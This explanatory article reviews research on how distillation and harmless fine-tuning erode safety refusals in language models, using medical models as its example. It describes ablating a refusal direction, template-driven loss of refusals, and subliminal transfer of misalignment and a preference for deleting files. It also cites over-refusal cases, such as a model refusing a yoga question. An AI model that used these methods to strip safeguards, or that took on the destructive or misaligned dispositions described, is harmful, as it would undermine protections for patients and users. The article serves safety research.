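# Black-box distillation and the loss of safety tuning in medical language models

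## Distillation, safety tuning and medical language models

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to turn large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and developers now also use it to build specialised language models, including medical ones. Most commercial language models have also gone through safety tuning, which trains them to refuse or redirect harmful requests. A student may learn its teacher's medical knowledge without learning to refuse such requests.

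Suppose a company wants a small medical model that can run on a hospital's own machines. It sends a larger model tens of thousands of medical exam questions, keeps the answers that match the answer key, and trains the small model on them. The training set contains no harmful requests or refusals. If someone later asks the small model for help harming a patient, it may comply even though the larger model would have refused. Jahan and Sun (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, with the medical model Meditron-7B as teacher. Their student gave unsafe answers more often than either the teacher or the model it had started from.

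### From probabilities to text

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. A developer who has the teacher's weights can read all these probabilities, but a customer who pays for access over the internet usually gets only the chosen tokens.

The original method depended on the probabilities. Rich Caruana and his team had trained a small classifier on a larger one's labels in 2006, as Techzine recounts, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that a teacher's wrong answers carry information as well. An image classifier that sees a BMW may give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two tells a student something about how the teacher generalises. To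 make such small numbers count in training, they softened the probabilities with a temperature T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for option i, and qᵢ is the resulting probability. Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary output. A higher T flattens the distribution, and the student trains to match the flattened version.

One of their experiments, on handwritten digits, bears on refusals. They removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set and trained it on the teacher's softened probabilities for the other digits. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong. After they raised its bias towards answering "3", a single number in the model, it got only 14 wrong, correctly recognising 98.6% of the examples of a digit absent from its training set. (They chose the size of that correction on the test set itself, which inflates the figure slightly.)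 The small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits were evidently enough for the student to learn to recognise a 3.

For the hospital supplier's student, a refusal is like the missing 3: the training set has no example of one. But the supplier has no probabilities either. With text alone, the target for each token collapses to 100% on whichever token the teacher happened to produce, and distillation reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The student then minimises

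−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer. No term in that sum refers to a prompt outside the training set.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, moved from matching a teacher's probabilities to training on its text for machine translation. They had full access to the teacher, but matching its probabilities over every possible sentence would have meant computing a sum with exponentially many terms, so they replaced the sum with the single best sentence a search could find. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and trained the student on those translations. For German to English, the single sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, yet their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) still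 divides translation methods into word-level matching, which needs the teacher's probabilities, and training on sentences the teacher has written.

Black-box distillation trains a student model only on the text a teacher model returns, without the teacher's weights or token probabilities. Plain fine-tuning on that text is the standard method, according to *SODA* (2026), though more elaborate ones exist. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for answers the network misclassified as the teacher's. Their 14-billion-parameter student was comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on one automatic evaluation of chat answers. Training on text alone can evidently transfer a lot of ability, but an average score for chat quality is weak evidence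 about refusals.

To see what distillation changed, one has to test the student model before distillation as well as after. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) does this, comparing the teacher on held-out prompts with its students before and after they were trained on 4,000 teacher answers.

### Refusals in the weights and filters around the model

A base model has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions in the same style. An instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. Developers first fine-tune it on requests paired with good answers. Then, in preference training, they compare several answers to the same request and train the model to favour the better one. Safety tuning applies the same methods to harmful requests paired with refusals,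 and to comparisons in which the refusal is preferred. After many such examples, the model becomes likely to produce the opening words of a refusal whenever a request resembles the harmful ones. This tendency is stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the tendency. Safety tuning can also cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses a legitimate request, such as a clinician's question about a toxic dose.

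A deployed service may also refuse through a separate program that reads the prompt or the draft answer and blocks it, whatever the model itself would have done. Jahan and Sun describe current medical models as combining safety-tuned reward models (which score answers during training), refusal classifiers and moderation filters. The customer sees only the final text, so an outsider who receives a refusal can't tell which layer produced it. A filter is not part of the model's weights, so a student model can't inherit it by copying them. At most, the student can learn to imitate the filter's refusal messages, and only if some of them end up in the training data. Exam questions would rarely trigger a filter.

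Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built Alpaca, an early and well-documented student model, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B, a base model, on 52,000 outputs of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. This cost under $600, and in a blind comparison Alpaca won 90 pairings and its teacher won 89, effectively a tie. The researchers wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures. Their public demo filtered content with OpenAI's moderation service, but the filter ran outside the model, and they acknowledged that people could bypass it once the weights were released. They later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies. Since Alpaca began as a base model, it had little safety tuning to lose, and any refusals it showed probably came from the teacher's outputs.

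### Low-rank adaptation

Jahan and Sun trained their student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs few computing resources, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k, and training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the student begins as an exact copy of its starting model. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter note-writing model for which the developers trained under 1% of the weights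 this way. The model's behaviour, including its refusals, can still change when the original weights are fixed, because BA alters the output of every layer it is added to. Subtracting BA restores the starting model but also removes the medical training.

### What a medical language model is

A medical language model is usually a general model that developers have adapted to medical text and tasks. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. The first is continued pretraining, which repeats next-token training on biomedical papers, guidelines or clinical notes. The paper lists Meditron, built on LLaMA-2, as an example. Developers then train the model on instruction data so that it responds in a useful form. ChatDoctor was trained on clinical consultations, and MedAlpaca on medical questions and answers. Some developers add preference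 training to discourage undesirable outputs. Many use LoRA or a related method because hospitals and university groups can seldom afford to retrain a whole model.

A developer can enter this sequence at different points, and the choice affects refusals. Much of the work begins from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. These models often come in base and instruct versions. A team that starts from the instruct version has existing refusals to preserve, while one that starts from the base version has to add them. Training on medical exam questions will not teach the base model to refuse.

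### Two kinds of unsafe answer

In medicine, "unsafe" covers two failures. A model may help someone who wants to injure themselves or another person, or to misuse drugs, or it may give wrong or overconfident advice to someone who means well. Sha and colleagues are mostly concerned with the second failure, and name false reassurance, omissions, and plausible answers without supporting evidence. Safety tuning addresses the first much more directly. A model could refuse every harmful request and still tell a patient with a heart attack to rest, and a model that refused every medical question would leave out information that patients need.

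The two failures also call for different tests. To identify wrong advice, testers need to compare a model's answers with clinical evidence or an expert's answer. To measure assistance with harm, they send the model a fixed set of harmful prompts and report the unsafe-answer rate (also called the violation rate or attack success rate), which is the share of prompts that receive an answer judged unsafe. Another model, called a judge model, often labels the answers as safe or unsafe, so the rate depends on the judge as well as the prompts. Jahan and Sun define unsafe answers as those that are harmful, medically dangerous or unethical, and their prompts cover unproven treatments as well as self-harm and bioterrorism. A single rate over such a set mixes the two failures to some extent.

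### Inherited, kept or lost

The supplier's student may inherit the teacher's refusals, keep those of its starting model, or lose them. In a hypothetical case where the teacher's unsafe-answer rate is 10% and the starting model's is 30%, a student near 10% seems to have inherited the teacher's refusals, one near 30% has probably kept its starting model's, and one at 60% has lost refusals.

In real results, refusal rates may not show where a student's refusals came from. If the teacher and the starting model have the same rate, a student that matches both could have got its refusals from either. Two models with equal rates may also refuse different prompts, which only a prompt-by-prompt comparison would show. A student can also lose refusals for reasons that have little to do with its teacher. The supplier's training is benign fine-tuning, which means further training on data that contains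 no harmful requests or answers. Training on human-written exam answers, with no teacher involved, would also be benign fine-tuning.

### Permission and intent

Some owners of teacher models support distillation. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) offered developers a way to store the outputs of the company's larger models and fine-tune a smaller one on them. According to its guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 safety categories, including instructions for self-harm, and blocks deployment if too many examples in a category fail. The company is now winding down the fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. A developer who trains an open-weight student on rented hardware has no such check unless they run one themselves.

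Unauthorised copying breaks the model owner's terms, and it can happen on a very large scale if Anthropic is right that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to draw 28.8 million conversations from its Claude models. Jahan and Sun also write about an attacker who wants a medical model's abilities without its restraints. But they ask, too, whether distillation on harmless answers "can accidentally erase alignment". That question applies to the hospital supplier, who may have permission for every query and no wish to remove any restraints. The training loss is the same whether or not the copying is authorised. Contract terms and account bans may stop an unauthorised copier, but they don't help a well-meaning developer who has never tested the finished student model on harmful requests.

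## Why training on safe answers can weaken refusals

Averaged over the hospital supplier's N pairs of a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, the fine-tuning loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log q(y | x)

Here θ is the student's weights, and q(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to the whole answer. Because none of the N prompts is harmful, two students can have the same loss even if one refuses a request for help hurting a patient and the other complies.

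### Equal losses, opposite behaviour

Two student models could fit the exam answers equally well, each with an average loss of 0.8 nats (the unit of −log q when the logarithm is natural), even if one refuses 95% of harmful prompts and the other refuses 5%. The loss is the same because the average includes no harmful prompts.

If 1% of the training examples are harmful prompts paired with refusals, the first student has a lower loss than the second. If we count a refusal as a single event, whatever its wording, the first student's loss on each of these examples is −ln 0.95 = 0.051 nats, and the second's is −ln 0.05 = 2.996 nats. Averaged over the whole training set, the gap is 0.01 × (2.996 − 0.051), or about 0.029 nats. This is small compared with 0.8, but it is the only difference between the two students' losses.

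The refusal term also mostly affects the student that refuses too little. If p is the probability of refusing and s = ln(p/(1 − p)), the slope of the refusal term with respect to s is −0.01(1 − p). The size of this slope is 0.0095 for the second student and 0.0005 for the first. This is one reason why adding a few refusals to the data is an obvious remedy. Without refusals in the data, the slope is zero for both students.

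A zero slope doesn't mean that refusals stay where they were, because exam questions and harmful prompts pass through the same weights. One training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of L. To first order, with step size η, the log-probability of a refusal r to a harmful prompt h changes by

Δ log q(r | h) ≈ η × average over (x, y) of [∇log q(r | h) · ∇log q(y | x)]

The dot product is positive if the weight changes that make an exam answer more likely also make the refusal more likely, and negative if they make the refusal less likely. The training objective doesn't determine its sign. The outcome depends on the starting model's refusal rate and gradients, and on how much the changes made for exam questions carry over to other prompts. If the starting model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, training can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points but could lower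 it by as many as 95.

Some researchers blame individual training examples whose gradients conflict with refusing. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by ranking harmless instruction-following examples by how closely their gradients resembled that of a harmful training set. They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 examples. The model's unsafe-answer rate rose from 6.2% before training to 76.2% after 100 random examples, and to 52.7% after the 100 that least resembled harmful data. Selecting examples this way helped, but most of the damage remained, though even the least conflicting examples in a dataset may still conflict somewhat. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such selection might fail. It shows that even if the first updates avoid the weights on which refusals depend,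 the curvature of the loss can steer later updates into them.

The size of the update matters too. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, 100 examples left the Llama model at 2.4%, slightly safer than before, but 5,000 examples took it to 44.8%. Their full fine-tuning was also unusually destructive. The model's score on MMLU, a four-option exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA model still scored 65.3% after 5,000 examples, so a developer who checked only its exam score would have seen little wrong. A hospital supplier would probably use LoRA on thousands of examples. The effect of this training depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, given the same 5,000 examples with LoRA, went only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

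### Refusals a few tokens deep

Benign fine-tuning weakens refusals often enough (Qi et al., 2023) that researchers have looked for a common cause. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the corresponding base model to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its unsafe-answer rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that such an apology rarely comes before detailed help, so safety tuning can get most of its effect by making that kind of opening more likely.

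To test this, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of safety-tuned models and their base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a tuned model has begun a harmful answer, little stops it from continuing much as its base version would.

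Harmless training data can disturb the openings of refusals. Instruct models give very high probability to stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when they receive an ordinary request. Fine-tuning examples often start directly with the answer, so the loss on the first tokens is high and the gradients there are large. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the resulting large updates also alter the openings of refusals, which occupy the same positions. A medical dataset whose answers begin with an option letter or a line of clinical reasoning would differ from the stock openings in the same way.

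The timing fits the hypothesis. On a dataset of dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat's unsafe-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten training steps and was only 25.5% after more than 600. On a dataset of database queries, it reached 13.6% after ten steps and ended at 14.9%. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* predicts that damage grows with the fourth power of training time. That would mean a slow start, so the theory doesn't seem to describe these runs.

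Smaller early steps reduced the damage, as expected if the early steps cause it. In a separate set of runs, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and the model trained on summaries ended at 3.8% instead of 23.4%, with no loss of summarising quality. Adding a loss that penalises changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens brought the rate down to 3.2%. The penalty without the gradual start left it at 23.1%, so the smaller steps accounted for nearly all the improvement on this dataset. On the database queries, the penalty alone reduced the rate from 15.4% to 2.0%. The evidence that early steps matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that early tokens do, at least for harmless data. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT hardly changed on any of the harmless datasets, but it also trained at a quarter of Llama's learning rate.

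Later work gives the idea of shallow refusals some theoretical support. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which the gradients of standard safety tuning concentrate on the early tokens, leaving the model's predictions for later tokens close to the base model's. Different training can make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard preference training and a staged version suppress the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged version. The depth of a starting model's refusals therefore depends on how its developer trained it, which someone who downloads the weights usually can't tell.

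Guo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overrides refusals more than it erases them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety tuning on about 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless ones, which raised its unsafe-answer rate from 0% to 59.6%. Forcing its answers to begin with a refusal phrase lowered the rate to 2.1%. This is weak evidence on its own, because doing so also worked on a base model that had never had safety tuning. Decoding the activations of intermediate layers into tokens gives better evidence. After the harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher.

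They also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time, and found that copying the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The model computes its output directly from that layer, so a figure close to 100% would be expected wherever the damage began. Copying earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happens late. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0%, which is also easier to explain if the model still distinguishes harmful requests internally.

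### A direction that controls refusal

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, known as its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

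They computed a candidate vector at every layer and at each token position between the instruction and the answer, then chose the one that most strongly affected refusals in a separate set of prompts. In each of the 13 models they studied, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single vector, r, was enough to change whether the model refused. Removing the activations' component along r made the models comply with harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. With r added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

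Choosing the vector by its effect is important because a difference between two averages also reflects anything else that separates the two sets of prompts, such as subject or style, and much of that may have nothing to do with refusing.

Benign fine-tuning could weaken refusals by rotating this direction, or by making harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction in three models during instruction fine-tuning. The direction rotated in all three, and most of the rotation came early, often within the first pass through the data. This timing matches the experiments on shallow refusals, but the researchers only guess that the rotation contributes to the loss of safety.

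Other researchers dispute that a single direction controls refusal. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that a model still refused 20% of harmful prompts after that direction was removed, down from 68%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separated 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusals and over-refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions, any of which can control refusal. If that is right, a student could rotate away from one direction and still refuse through another. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) accordingly treats it as an open question whether similarity to the original direction tracks compliance with harmful requests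 at all.

Recognising harm and refusing it also seem to be separate steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's activations clustered by whether the prompt was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, but by whether the model went on to refuse at the last token before the answer. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that an internal signal survives.

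The tokens between those two places belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's turn begins. When Zhao and colleagues left out the markers that follow the instruction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful prompts dropped from 96.0% to 58.9%, and two other models lost 15 to 17 points. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that the markers opening the assistant's turn carry a much clearer signal of harm than the words of the answer. The model also computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer at the last marker. The refusal direction seen in the activations and the shallow refusal seen in the text may therefore be the same event.

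### Distilling with and without the chat template

If refusals are tied this closely to the template, it should matter whether a student's training data uses it. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested this with three teacher-student pairs of instruct models: LLaMA-3.1-8B with LLaMA-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B with Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-3B. They trained the students with LoRA for eight passes through 11,435 examples from Dolly-15k, a dataset of harmless general instructions with reference answers. One version of the training data used each model's own chat template, and the other presented the same content as plain text with simple headings.

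The loss for the distilled students had two equal parts:

L = ½ L_ref + ½ L_teacher

L_ref is the ordinary loss on the reference answers, and L_teacher measures how far the student's token probabilities are from the teacher's. Training with both losses is not black-box distillation, because a customer who receives only text could not compute L_teacher. The experiment also has an ordinary fine-tuning arm, which uses only L_ref and no teacher. That arm uses the same kind of loss as black-box distillation, but on reference answers instead of a teacher's.

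Budathoki and colleagues tested every student on four sets of harmful prompts and used automatic judges to assess the answers. They kept the chat template in place, as a deployed model would normally run. AdvBench has 520 prompts, JailbreakBench has 200, and SORRY-Bench has 440 across 44 categories of unsafe request. HarmBench has 320 harmful behaviours, each with five test prompts. The table gives the unsafe-answer rates the researchers report on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, where the changes were largest.

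| Student and benchmark | Starting model | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | Reference answers only, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% | 53.18% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% | 13.25% |
| LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% | 28.71% |
| LLaMA, HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% | 22.50% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% | 41.67% |
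| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% | 31.94% |

Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on every benchmark, and it did more harm than distillation on plain text in every case. The size of the effect varied widely. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate of unsafe responses more than tripled, while LLaMA's rose by about four points. Rates stayed much lower on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, where the highest was 11%, for Qwen on JailbreakBench. A developer who tested the distilled Gemma only on AdvBench would have found a rate of 4% and might have released it.

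The last column shows that refusals weakened even without a teacher. Gemma lost as much on SORRY-Bench from the reference answers alone as from distillation, and Qwen's results were nearly the same either way. But on HarmBench, LLaMA and Gemma did clearly worse with a teacher. The larger models were vulnerable too. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on the reference answers with the chat template, its rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.05% to 46.36%.

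That last result complicates the comparison with the teacher. Most of the paper describes the teachers as ordinary instruct models, which would mean the Gemma student moved far from its teacher's 12%. But an appendix table calls the teachers fine-tuned and gives them higher instruction-following scores than the untouched models. If the Gemma teacher had already been fine-tuned on Dolly with the chat template, its own refusals may have been weak, and the student could have inherited some of that weakness.

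In the paper's main table, several entries for ordinary fine-tuning on AdvBench and JailbreakBench look like fractions in a column of percentages. For example, LLaMA's rate on JailbreakBench appears to fall from 7.25% to 0.07%, but the second figure is probably 7%. Gemma's 0.015 after plain-text fine-tuning would be 1.5%, exactly its starting rate. Read as printed, these entries would mean that ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated unsafe answers. The main table also gives Gemma 28.71% on SORRY-Bench after plain-text fine-tuning, but another table gives 17.80%. The 28.71% may be a copying error, since it is also LLaMA's figure in the chat-template arm.

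LLaMA's HarmBench rate rose from 12.18% to 29.81% after plain-text distillation, but this may be a quirk of one run. Budathoki and colleagues use the result as evidence that distillation weakens refusals whatever the format. However, two other ways of matching the teacher's probabilities on plain text left the same student at about 12.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning on plain text gave 12.19%. The harm from the chat template looks well supported for LLaMA, since both alternatives still gave more than 26% when the template was used.

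### How much plain text protects

Students trained on plain text may have kept their refusals partly because training changed them less. Budathoki and colleagues measured usefulness by how much a student's wording overlapped with reference answers. Gemma's score rose from 22.35 to 30.18 when it was trained with the chat template, but only to 23.63 when it was trained on plain text. The researchers doubt that plain-text students were safer merely because they followed instructions less well, since LLaMA distilled on plain text was less useful than LLaMA fine-tuned with the template, yet gave more unsafe answers on HarmBench. This argument depends on the doubtful 29.81% figure.

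The researchers also trained Gemma on a mix of the two formats. With half of the examples in the chat template, Gemma gained nearly all of the usefulness (29.60) but also showed most of the full safety loss, with an unsafe-answer rate of 38.94% on SORRY-Bench.

Plain-text training looks less safe when models are tested without the chat template. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's starting model gave unsafe answers to 19.92% of harmful prompts in this format. The student distilled on plain text did so for 40.99%, and the student distilled with the template for 71.51%. For Qwen, the plain-text student did worse than the template student, with 57.65% unsafe answers against 54.09%. Much of the damage from plain-text training seems to appear when the prompts are also plain text, so a test with the chat template misses it. A hospital that controls how prompts reach the model could require the template, but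 the publisher of an open-weight model can't, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

Budathoki and colleagues also tested mixed pairs, in which either the teacher or the student used the template and the other used plain text. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage, but their results support a narrower claim. Gemma reached 18.33% on SORRY-Bench, barely above its starting rate, when only the student used the template, and 16.90% when only the teacher did. The large loss appeared when both used it. This is hard to reconcile with the 53.18% that Gemma reached with the template and no teacher, unless a teacher working from plain text somehow limits the damage. They report no usefulness scores for the mixed pairs, so these students may simply have learned less.

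### What happened to the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues looked for an internal change by computing a refusal direction for each model before and after distillation, using SORRY-Bench prompts as the harmful set and Dolly prompts as the harmless set. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Gemma's similarity was 0.53 after distillation with the chat template, a rotation of about 58 degrees, and 0.99 after distillation on plain text, a rotation of about 8 degrees. The corresponding similarities were 0.54 and 0.99 for Qwen, and 0.75 and 0.97 for LLaMA.

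They also measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along each model's own direction. With the chat template, Gemma's gap shrank from 369 to 176 and Qwen's from 118 to 83, but LLaMA's hardly changed, going from 20.4 to 18.5. On plain text, all three gaps stayed close to their starting values.

Within each family, the template that reduced refusals more also rotated the direction further. Across families, the size of the rotation poorly matches the loss of refusals. Qwen's direction rotated about as far as Gemma's, but its rate on SORRY-Bench rose by less than 5 points, while Gemma's rose by 35. LLaMA had the largest increase on HarmBench and the smallest rotation. The choice of prompts is also a problem because the students had just trained on Dolly. Their activations on Dolly prompts would probably shift whether or not refusals were involved, and that alone would rotate the measured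 direction. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, these researchers did not select the vector by its effect on refusals.

The researchers later tested how the rotated direction affected answers to 40 harmful prompts. Removing it from students distilled with the chat template raised the unsafe-answer rate from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen, so it still controlled many of the remaining refusals. In LLaMA the rate fell from 35% to 20%, but nine of the 40 answers had become repetitive or off-topic, and the judge counted those as safe. Adding the starting model's direction to the students distilled on plain text made all three safer, as Arditi and colleagues would predict for almost any chat model. The researchers did not add it to the students distilled with the chat template, which had lost the most refusals, so it remains unclear whether the rotation caused that loss.

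## Dispositions a student does take from its teacher

When researchers deliberately change a trait in a teacher model, its students sometimes change too, even if they train only on harmless answers that never mention the trait. The choice of teacher can therefore matter, although Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student lost about as many refusals on SORRY-Bench without a teacher as with one.

### Subliminal learning

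Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) saying that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest. According to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, though it never saw the owl prompt. Cloud's team also fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned, and the misalignment passed to students through numbers too.

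The effect replicates, though not in every model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, compared each student with a control trained on numbers the same model generated without the special prompt. A Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. Gemma showed a weaker effect and Ministral-8B almost none. Some Qwen students named elephants, dogs or tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers prompted to favour those animals. Reading the data would not have exposed the trait, since a simple classifier could barely tell the two sets of numbers apart.

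*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that transfer has been reliable only when teacher and student start from the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A prompt about cats shifts the teacher's activations by roughly the same vector on every input, and a student trained on the resulting text learns a similar shift. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's preference for cats. Besides making the model favour cats, the vector slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way that depends on the model's weights. Adopting the vector can therefore help a student with the same weights fit the teacher's numbers, but it may not help a student with different weights at all. Adding OLMo's own trait vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers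 of a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it vanished under full fine-tuning and was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank that varied by animal. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with its training prompt, but in only 12.9% with no prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. This offers medical developers limited reassurance, because many use LoRA and may well deploy a model with its training prompt.

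A student can also pick up a preference from ordinary sentences. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects while its prompt told it to love a particular animal, and a second model discarded unfaithful paraphrases. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral one. When the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles but under 4 for the other three animals.

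In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a trait with more serious consequences, a preference for deleting files and accounts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to have this preference, had it plan safe tasks such as listing directories, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. Students built on the same model then chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the starting model. The rate also rose when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, so a shared starting model isn't always necessary. The size of the effect is uncertain, because three training runs of the same experiment gave rates from 8.8% to 59.8%. The filter also removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the filtering itself left a pattern in the data.

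### Weakening a teacher's refusals by degrees

A loss of refusals can apparently pass from teacher to student as well. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each as both teacher and student. They suppressed the teacher's refusals to five degrees by altering its activations as it generated text, and had it answer 1,000 harmless general prompts at each degree. They kept only the prompts that the teacher had answered coherently both with and without the alteration. They then trained one student on each set of answers, using a form of LoRA, and tested each student on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

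Their transfer ratio compares the student's change with the teacher's:

τ = (S_weak − S_normal) / (T_weak − T_normal)

T_weak and T_normal are the unsafe-answer rates of the weakened and normal teachers, and S_weak and S_normal are those of their students. A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's loss reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. The table omits the mildest level, at which the teachers changed too little for the ratio to mean much.

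| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama τ | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Level 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Level 3 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Level 4 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Level 5 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

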